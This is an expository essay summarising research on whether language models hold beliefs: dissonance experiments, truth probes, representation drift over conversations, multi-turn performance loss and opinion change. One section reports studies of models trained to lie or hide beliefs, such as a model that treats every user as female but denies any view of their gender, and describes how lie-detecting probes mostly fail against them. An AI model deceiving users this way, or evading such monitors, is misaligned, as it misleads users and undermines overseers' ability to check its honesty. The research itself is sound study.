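People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have just done. In a standard experiment, people write an essay defending a position they oppose, and afterwards they often like the position more. The change is usually larger when they think they chose freely to write the essay. Leon Festinger explained the change as a result of cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable feeling of conflict that people can reduce by changing their opinion. People who were ordered to write the essay can blame the order, so they have less conflict to resolve.

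Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on an unrelated statistical topic. After each essay, in the same conversation, they told it to ignore the essay and give its true opinion of Putin on four questions. GPT-4o rated Putin more positively after writing in favour of him than after writing on the unrelated topic, and more negatively after writing against him.

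A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. In some conversations, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In others, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows how far its ratings moved toward the essay's position, measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual ratings.

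| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Against Putin | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Lehr and colleagues accept that the essays could have affected the later ratings simply because both were in the same transcript. But they argue that this wouldn't explain why the effect was larger when GPT-4o was given an apparent choice, and that GPT-4o therefore has something that works like a human sense of self. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality. Controlling for those ratings made little difference to the result.

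Cummins and colleagues disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. People have no reason to feel dissonance about an essay someone else wrote, so this suggests that the model was responding to the text in its prompt. They also argue that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that they never claimed the model was sentient, and offer new data that they believe refute the finding about authorship.

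Even if that finding holds, it doesn't explain the effect of choice, though learning to predict human writing might. An essay someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinions than one they were ordered to write, so a model trained on human text could predict more favourable ratings of Putin after a voluntary essay praising him. It would then be reproducing a pattern in how people talk, without any conflict to resolve.

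Lehr and colleagues point out that their effects were much larger than those in experiments on people. This may be because repeated answers from one model are likely to vary less than answers from hundreds of people who started with different opinions of Putin. The effect size *d* is the change in ratings divided by their spread, so a one-point change gives a *d* of 2 if the spread is half a point, but only 0.5 if the spread is two points.

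Other language-model systems don't always show the pattern. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people built on language models. Some of these simulated people had to follow steps based on a particular theory of attitude change. One version, the minimal actor, showed no attitude change in any of the experiments.

### Being committed to what one has said

Those who think the difference is one of kind can accept nearly all of the evidence about human error, because their argument is about what normally happens after a person makes a claim. People remember many of their claims and act on them, other people hold them to what they said, and most feel some pressure to resolve a contradiction when someone points it out.

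Philosophers have described this as a matter of commitment. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, Charles Hamblin imagined that each speaker in a discussion has a commitment store, a public list of the statements they have accepted. Asserting something adds it to the list, and withdrawing it takes it off. The list need not match what the speaker privately believes. If it contains a contradiction, the other speakers can demand that the speaker withdraw one of the claims.

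In the Rome and New York example, the model's first answer puts "Rome is further north" in its store, and the remark about the coat adds "New York is further north". The user is entitled to object, and the model should withdraw one of the claims, but its reply about "climatic terms" leaves both in place. We can describe the failure this way without deciding whether the model believed either claim.

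Robert Brandom gave commitment a larger role in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it if challenged, and to allow others to rely on it. The speaker is also committed to whatever follows from it. People in a conversation keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. If someone keeps making claims that they won't defend or withdraw, others stop relying on what they say.

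A user can easily keep this kind of score for a chat model from the transcript, but it is harder to say who is responsible for what the model says. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about refunds. It held the company responsible for the chatbot's words and rejected the idea that the chatbot itself was responsible. A model's contradiction can also damage its developer's reputation, but the next user starts a new conversation, where the contradiction doesn't count against the model. This difference from people is a matter of social arrangements, and no experiment is needed to establish it. It may not be permanent, because companies could give a model a lasting public record and make its past answers count against it.

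People and models differ less in memory than they seem to, since the people in Wu's experiment usually failed to notice that someone had swapped a choice they had made moments before. It is also uncertain how much they differ in acting on what they say they believe. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models stated predicted their decisions well, while psychologists have long known that people's stated attitudes often fail to predict what they do. Neither finding comes from giving people and models the same decisions, so they don't show which is more consistent. Researchers have also repeated false claims to both people and models.

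The case for a difference in kind depends most on assumption when it comes to the pressure to repair a contradiction. Psychologists have linked attitude change in people to arousal and discomfort. Lehr and colleagues assume that a language model can't experience either, and their experiment could not have detected them. The choice-blindness studies also don't show how people behave when they are caught in a contradiction and have to choose between the two claims. Many participants were surprised and curious when the experimenters revealed the trick at the end, but the trick gave them an excuse for contradicting themselves.

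A fairer test would give people and models the same kind of written record of their own statements, point out a real contradiction in it, and not explain how it arose. If the difference is only one of degree, both should usually withdraw one of the claims, and both should sometimes make excuses. Researchers would also need to check whether the choice lasts. Someone who has settled on Rome, for example, should still be planning around it when the conversation returns to the weather.

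## Whether models represent truth internally, and whether it lasts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that nothing inside a language model separates true claims from false ones. People who credit models with beliefs generally expect to find an internal state that does. The role-play account suggests that any such state might change with the character the model is playing. Researchers can test these ideas on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

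### How a probe works

A researcher starts with a large set of short statements, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". She gives each one to the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole sentence. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each statement. A linear probe turns the list *h* into a probability that the statement is true:

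*P*(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, and *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* until the probability is high for true statements and low for false ones. The language model doesn't change. We can picture *w* as a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction, with true statements lying further along it than false ones.

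A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can score well by picking up accidental features of its training statements. Researchers therefore test it on a topic it hasn't seen. For example, they might train it on statements about animals and companies, then check whether it rates "Rome is further north than New York" as more likely to be true than the reverse.

A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *When Context Changes* (2026) describes dialogues in which a value changes partway through and the model has to report the current one. When models wrongly gave the old value, a probe still assigned the current value an average probability of more than 80%.

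### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected models to represent internally whether a statement is true, because this would help them predict text. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception.

They wrote 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They then trained a classifier (a small neural network rather than a linear probe) on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for the other model. When they asked OPT-6.7B directly whether statements were true, its accuracy was about 54%, little better than guessing, even with a few labelled examples.

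The paper also gives an example of how writing one word at a time can lead a model to say something that its own activations represent as false. A sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest" is hard to finish correctly, and GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, although Pluto is the second largest.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe gives the first a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the second a probability *p*⁻. Training looks for a direction that makes two numbers small:

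consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as rational credences in a claim and its denial should. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. For the claim that Rome is north of New York and its denial, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give a consistency loss of 0.64 and a confidence loss of 0.81. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give losses of 0 and 0.25, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0 and 0.0025. Before training, the method subtracts the average activations of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which word was used.

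Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. The method can separate answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling gave higher accuracy.

They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe, which reads the model's internal state, did not lose accuracy on UnifiedQA, scoring 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

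In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark combined probes with causal evidence and drew a stronger conclusion, that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements along a line. One of their probes needs hardly any training, because its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how such a direction could arise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can better predict what comes next if it distinguishes the two kinds of text. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which reduced its prediction errors further.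 This is a counterexample, at least in a toy model, to the argument that training on prediction can't produce a state that tracks truth.

### What else a probe might have found

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results. But their probes did badly on negated sentences. When the training statements included no negations, the probes were right about only 37–41% of negated scientific facts, which is worse than chance. Adding the original, un-negated facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set raised this only to 53–60%.

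They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Contrast-consistent search has the same weakness, because both of its losses fall to zero for any property that exactly one of the two answers has, such as being the answer most people would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once the difference between "yes" and "no" is subtracted, the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

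A test could use claims that most people get wrong, such as "Philadelphia is further north than Rome." A probe would label this claim true if it tracked popular opinion and false if it tracked latitude.

Later work explains part of the trouble with negation. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two directions are involved, and we can write the activations for a statement as:

*a* = *μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P

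Here *μ* is an average, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *t*_G marks truth in both kinds of sentence, while *t*_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns the sum of the two. If they are at right angles, the gap it finds between true and false statements is proportional to:

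ordinary statements: |*t*_G|² + |*t*_P|²

negated statements: |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

When *t*_P is the longer of the two, the second gap is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked both directions through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and *t*_G dominated in the middle layers. So a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got almost every negated sentence backwards in layers 4–10 but classified them well in the middle layers. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of an older model. But it shows that at least some models have a state that handles "not" correctly.

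Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions work best for facts the model can look up in its weights. The direction emerged in later layers for arithmetic and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes trained on simple facts transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. Truth directions therefore only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the same kind of state should mark truth on every subject.

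The direction can still work after a fair amount of retraining. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations together with their negations, and applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model. Given one true and one false statement that weren't used in the fitting, the direction ranked the true one higher 94–100% of the time, depending on the version. It was less reliable for classifying single statements. When the threshold let through only 1% of false statements, it typically identified just half of the true ones.

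### Probes as lie detectors

If a model has a truth-related internal state, a probe should be able to detect when the model says something that the state marks as false. Liars' Bench, a set of tests that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes models told to lie and models trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that existing detectors did little better than chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings.

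Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think such results are hard to interpret. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or learned to repeat the sentence as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

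They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two versions of Qwen, and checked that each one's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One of them treated every user as female. It translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine "allée", but when a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender.

The researchers scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%. An established type of probe scored 85% when ordinary models were told to lie, but 52% on models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

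The model may still have represented the hidden beliefs even though the probes failed on trained lies. The new probe still scored 85% when the model was told, rather than trained, to hide a belief about the user's gender, so the training seems to have changed something the probe relied on. But a low probe reading is not yet good evidence that a model believes what it says. Even small technical choices can affect the results. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how one influential earlier test set its threshold, the share of lies it caught fell from at least 96% to 73%.

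### Gemma's representations during a conversation

Most of these probes read isolated sentences, but the remark about the coat came twenty turns into a chat. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to a truth direction as a conversation goes on. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, mainly used the largest version of Google's open Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters.

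The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions with the help of a language model, which then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. The finished sets were balanced, so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring "yes". Some questions were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others concerned the subject of a particular conversation. For each question, the researchers supplied both answers in turn and recorded the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no". This showed how the model represented each answer, including answers it would not have given itself.

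They trained a probe on 90% of the general questions and tested it on the rest. If *φ*(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, before conversion to a probability, their summary measure is:

margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, correct answer) − *φ*(*q*, incorrect answer)]

The sum covers all the questions in a set. If the probe scores "no" at 3 and "yes" at −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative total means the probe rates incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones.

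In the first experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The script included two questions that the assistant answered wrongly. Gemma mostly followed the instruction, and its accuracy on new general questions fell from 99% to 12%. The margin also became negative. The probe might therefore have been detecting the answer that the model was supposed to give, which in an ordinary chat is usually the true one.

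To deal with this, Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together. The new direction had to pick out the correct answer in both, whatever the model was supposed to say. They used these stricter probes in the main experiments.

They then gave Gemma two conversations it hadn't taken part in, presenting the assistant's replies as its own. In one, from earlier research, the assistant discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions hold to be centres of energy in the body, and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way. The table shows the share it got right.

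| Questions | New chat | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers chose which answers to the consciousness questions counted as "right", for example that the model has no subjective experiences. Philosophers disagree about some of these questions, so the chakras result is clearer.

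The representations flipped in a similar way when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, so the effect didn't depend on the borrowed scripts. In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for.

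Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after the assistant wrote science fiction about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed changes similar to those in the largest Gemma, but weaker, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the smallest model may just be worse at using context. Contrast-consistent search did no better than the labelled probes. The directions it found often performed worse than chance after a conversation, sometimes even on general facts.

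### How far the result goes

The experiments covered few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions, and the main ones were extreme. None included an accidental slip in an ordinary conversation, such as one about coats. General facts stayed steady, which suggests that the truth direction might well still favour Rome after a chat about New York's winters. In that case, the error would have occurred somewhere between the model's internal state and the sentence it produced.

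Lampinen and colleagues also didn't establish that the flipped state caused the wrong answers, because they measured it after supplying the answer. In a separate experiment, they pushed the activations just before an answer along a direction that made Gemma say "yes" more often in a new chat. The same push made it say "no" more often after the chakras conversation, but "yes" more often, as expected, in the consciousness conversation. This shows that a direction's effect can depend on the conversation, but the experiment tested a different state from the one that flipped. They don't have an explanation for the mechanism, and asking the test question might have changed the role the model was playing.

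The conversation results also come entirely from Gemma 3. Lampinen and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the opposite-day experiment with Qwen3 14B, but that model got only 52% of the consciousness questions right in a new chat, so there was no reliable baseline from which to measure a flip. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on the closed models that most people use, because companies don't release the activations. It's also hard to predict the result from a model's size. Cooney and colleagues, whose tests included open models with up to a trillion parameters, found that detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models. Yet among the Gemma models, it was the larger ones whose representations flipped. Larger models may have a clearer truth direction in a short prompt but a less stable one in a long conversation.

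### A changed belief or a changed role

Gemma may have come to believe what it had apparently been saying about chakras. A person who spent an evening arguing for chakras might also end up convinced and still know that sound can't cross a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues prefer a different interpretation, that Gemma's representations adapted to the role the conversation gave it while its underlying knowledge stayed the same.

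The argument between two models is good evidence for their view, since people don't usually change a belief and change it back every time the speaker changes. The weak effect of stories also fits, because telling a story doesn't mean claiming it is true. They think the similar results from replayed and live conversations also support their view, but these are less informative, because a belief that came from the transcript would also be the same in both cases.

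Another possibility, which goes back to Levinstein and Herrmann, is that the direction always marked the answer the current speaker would stand by, rather than the true answer. In a new chat, the two are normally the same. Training on opposite day rules out a direction that follows instructions to reverse every answer, but it doesn't rule out this one. If this is what happened, Gemma could have kept an accurate representation of chakras along another direction that the probe didn't read.

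The results of Sturgeon and colleagues make the puzzle harder. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to speak as Darwin barely changed its truth probe's output, which fits the role-play account. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at the assistant's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statement to the assistant's side made no significant difference. Other possible explanations include the choice of model and the difference between a short description of a character and a long conversation in which the assistant has already spoken as one.

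Sturgeon and colleagues did find that emergent misalignment changes more than the role a model plays. It occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. On a probe's scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28. Training on a historical character's answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05. In 82% of tests, the misaligned model also reasoned from false claims it had made, compared with 34.5% for the model trained on characters. Both the misaligned model's probe scores and its behaviour changed, as we should expect if its beliefs had changed.

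The same combination of tests could be applied to the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues came close to this when they added a final exchange in which the user asked for a review of the chat and the assistant criticised its own replies. The margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers, though it stayed below zero. But the assistant called its earlier claims misleading, so the exchange changed both the assistant's role and the information about the subject in the transcript.

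A cleaner experiment would change only the role. After the chakras conversation, the user could ask Gemma to act as an anatomy examiner, without commenting on anything it had said. Researchers would measure its internal state along the truth direction before it said anything more about chakras, then give it problems whose answers depend on whether chakras exist. They would also train a new probe within the conversation, in case the information had moved to another direction, and edit the state to see whether the solutions changed. If Gemma had only been playing a role, the state should return to normal as soon as it becomes the examiner, and its solutions should follow ordinary anatomy. If its belief had changed, its solutions as examiner should still treat chakras as real.

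## How answers change as a conversation grows longer

A long conversation is more likely than a short one to contain a contradiction, even if the model answers as well at the end as at the beginning. Suppose each reply after the first has a 1% chance of conflicting with something the model said earlier, whatever happens in the other replies. The chance of at least one conflict in a conversation with *n* replies is:

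1 − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This is about 9% for 10 replies and 39% for 50. So a user who catches a chat model contradicting itself late in a long conversation can't conclude that the length made the model worse.

Later replies also have more earlier ones to conflict with. Suppose instead that any two replies conflict with probability 0.04%. The second reply can conflict with one earlier reply and the 50th with 49, so the risk per reply rises from 0.04% to about 1.9% even if the replies don't get worse. Fifty replies form 1,225 pairs, and the chance of at least one conflict is again about 39%.

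Researchers have to keep the question the same to tell whether a model's answers really get worse as a conversation grows longer. They can compare its answers at different points in a conversation, or when it gets the same information in one message and split across several.

### The same task in one message or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing short programs, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds the details one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing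 which detail to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on tasks whose instructions were given either whole or in pieces over several turns. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The paper reports that performance fell from about 90% with the whole instruction to 65% with the pieces. The relative drop, averaged over all the models and tasks, was larger, at 39%. When the pieces were listed in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information, and the models did worse because the information arrived over several turns.

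The snowball problem suggests why. A model told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 may answer "three hours". When the next message mentions the melting, which leaves Jay with 12 an hour, the right answer becomes five hours, and the model has to abandon an answer that is part of the text it is continuing. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9% when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some problems may both invite early guesses and be harder to solve.

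Other patterns suggest that the models relied too much on what they had already written. In most of the tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, as if the model were patching its old answer. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single message. Longer replies tended to score lower on five of the six tasks, perhaps because they contained more assumptions that the user had never made. Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. When the user supplied new documents at every turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

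The best evidence that the earlier text does harm comes from a version in which the user ended by restating everything in one message. GPT-4o scored 59.1% without the restatement and 76.6% with it, but 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The unsuccessful exchange before the list must have caused the gap between 76.6% and 90.9%.

The decline depended little on the conversation's length. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got worse as soon as an instruction came in two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. They translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, because they could translate each sentence without knowing what came next.

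The models in these experiments mostly failed by keeping an early answer when new information should have changed it. The model that recommended a coat made almost the opposite mistake. It contradicted a correct answer about Rome that was already in its transcript, though nothing had given it a reason to change. The experiments show that a transcript can make later answers worse, but they don't explain that kind of contradiction.

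OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, also got lost about as badly as the other models, and their replies were about a third longer. Earlier, we saw that reasoning protected Qwen3 models from wrong answers planted in their transcripts. Reasoning may have helped more there because a model can recheck a calculation on its own, whereas it needs to hear more from the user to check a guess about what the user wants.

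A person asked how long Jay needs would probably ask for details. Laban and colleagues cite research in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop occurs because models misunderstand what the user intends, not because they lose ability. They report that a method designed to correct this misunderstanding greatly reduces the drop. Their explanation is compatible with the one about early guesses, because answering too soon usually means guessing what the user intends.

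### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues tried to separate two ways in which a model's average score could fall. A model might become unable to do some tasks, or it might still be able to do them but succeed less consistently. For each model and task they had ten scores between 0 and 100, and they defined:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

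Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of their attempts at ten problems. The first solves six of the problems every time and never solves the other four, so its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of them six or seven times out of ten and never solves the last one, so its average aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Retrying a failed problem would often help the second model but never the first.

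When models received the instructions in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst attempts at the same task typically differed by about 50 points. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's answers to single messages hardly varied, but about 30 points of unreliability remained when the task came in pieces. A slightly different word in an early reply can change the user's next message, and the conversations then diverge further.

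These definitions exaggerate the contrast between ability and reliability. If a model's chance of solving each problem fell from 95% to 65%, it would still nearly always succeed several times in ten attempts at a problem, but it would now usually fail several times as well. Its measured aptitude would hardly change and its measured unreliability would rise sharply, even though it had become worse at every problem. The results show that the models could usually still produce the right answers, but not that their ability was intact.

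The simulated user also caused some of the variation by rewording the same information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used a similar set-up with models that could search documents, and its simulated user phrased one clue in 11 different ways across 15 conversations. In Laban and colleagues' tests, setting the simulated user's temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5 points, so most of it remained.

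### Tests on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on the Python tasks.

Besides adding details, users change their minds about what they want. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested this on models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with giving the same problems in a single message. On software repairs, GPT-5.1 and several other agents often failed differently, using all 100 of their allowed tool calls without finishing.

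*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, so its results don't depend on a simulated user. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening questions to 59.0 on the first follow-ups, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Both then roughly levelled off. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and lost 25 points by the second follow-up. Follow-ups may be vaguer or harder than opening questions, though, so part of the drop may have come from the questions rather than the longer conversation.

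Some models are much better than others at using evidence from earlier in a conversation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this ability in models that handle both text and images, using three different conversation states. GPT-5 succeeded in all three states in 76 of 100 cases, which the paper describes as near-complete stability. On the paper's measure of degradation, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.8%, while Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, scored 98.1%.

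These experiments give good evidence that models often do worse after the first turn, but less evidence that they keep getting worse. In the tests on snowballs and patients, most of the decline came early. If a model's risk of contradicting itself also rose early and then levelled off, long conversations would still contain more contradictions, mainly because they contain more replies.

### How discussion and reading change a model's positions

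A transcript can also affect a model's opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them do something that added text to the transcript, then asked the question again. They used four activities:

- In the debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other.
- In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position using a particular technique, such as giving relevant facts or appealing to empathy.
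- In the reading condition, a model read political writing of up to 80,000 words.
- In the research condition, a model searched the web and wrote a report on a political subject.

Geng and colleagues measured the model's stated positions and its actions before and after each activity. For example, a model might say it supports veganism, or choose a vegan restaurant when it has to book a table. GPT-5-mini judged which position each action implied. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for persuasion with relevant facts.

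| Activity | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 / 40.6 | 24.9 / 40.0 | not tested |
| Persuasion | 72.7 / 43.3 | 27.2 / 37.8 | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5 / 10.1 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 27.2 / 23.3 |
| Research | 1.7 / 9.9 | 10.6 / 14.9 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

None of these changes is an error of fact. The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, while the reading and research were about political issues such as gun control and abortion. A thoughtful person might also change their position on a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument. Whether GPT-5 was right to do so depends on how good the arguments were, which the experiment didn't measure. Geng and colleagues also chose safety questions on which models disagreed, so they were likely to find positions that could change.

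The results therefore aren't evidence that GPT-5 would change its answer about Rome's latitude 55% of the time after a debate. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's answers about general facts were almost as accurate after long conversations as before them.

The smaller changes may partly be noise. If a model chooses one side of a question 90% of the time, two independent answers will differ 18% of the time, even if it reads nothing in between. The main results don't include a comparison in which the models were asked again without reading anything, so we can't tell how much of Claude's 18.4% change after reading came from the text. But noise shouldn't push answers in a consistent direction, and Geng and colleagues report that reading moved the models' stated positions towards the politics of the texts. After GPT-5 read conservative texts, the conservative share of its answers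 rose by 7.2 percentage points, from 21.6% to 28.8%. This effect is real, but about half the size of the figure in the table.

With conservative works, the share of positions that models changed kept growing as the excerpts increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive works, the change usually came early or not at all. Geng and colleagues had picked works that produced noticeable changes, so these results don't show how often length matters. The models also started out leaning progressive, which left them more room to move in the conservative direction.

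The change didn't seem to depend on specific arguments. In a smaller test with three conservative works, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each political question, and Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time. That rate is far above its average for reading, so the test wasn't typical, but the result suggests that the general character of a text can matter more than its content on the question. The role-play account predicts something similar. After tens of thousands of words of conservative writing, the most likely next speaker may be a conservative, even on a subject the writing never mentions.

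The models' stated positions and actions often changed by different amounts. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions but only 43.3% of its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed more of its actions than its stated positions. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, but actions continued to change as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues describe the two as correlated but not interchangeable.

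If one belief governed both a model's answers and its actions, we would expect them to change together. The close link that Smolin and Wilder found between capable models' stated probabilities and their decisions may be weaker after a long discussion. The action tasks may also have measured something slightly different from the questions, since choosing a restaurant depends on other things besides one's view of veganism.

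### Rules that models can repeat but don't follow

When a model contradicts itself in a long conversation, the most obvious explanation is that it has forgotten what it said. Zhu and Yuan's test, StateTrack-Bench, checks whether models forget instructions. A model receives a rule, such as never to recommend a product that costs more than $50, and then answers related questions that don't mention the rule. The researchers make two copies of the conversation. The model answers the next question in one copy and lists the instructions it has received in the other, so the request for a list can't remind it of the rule before it answers.

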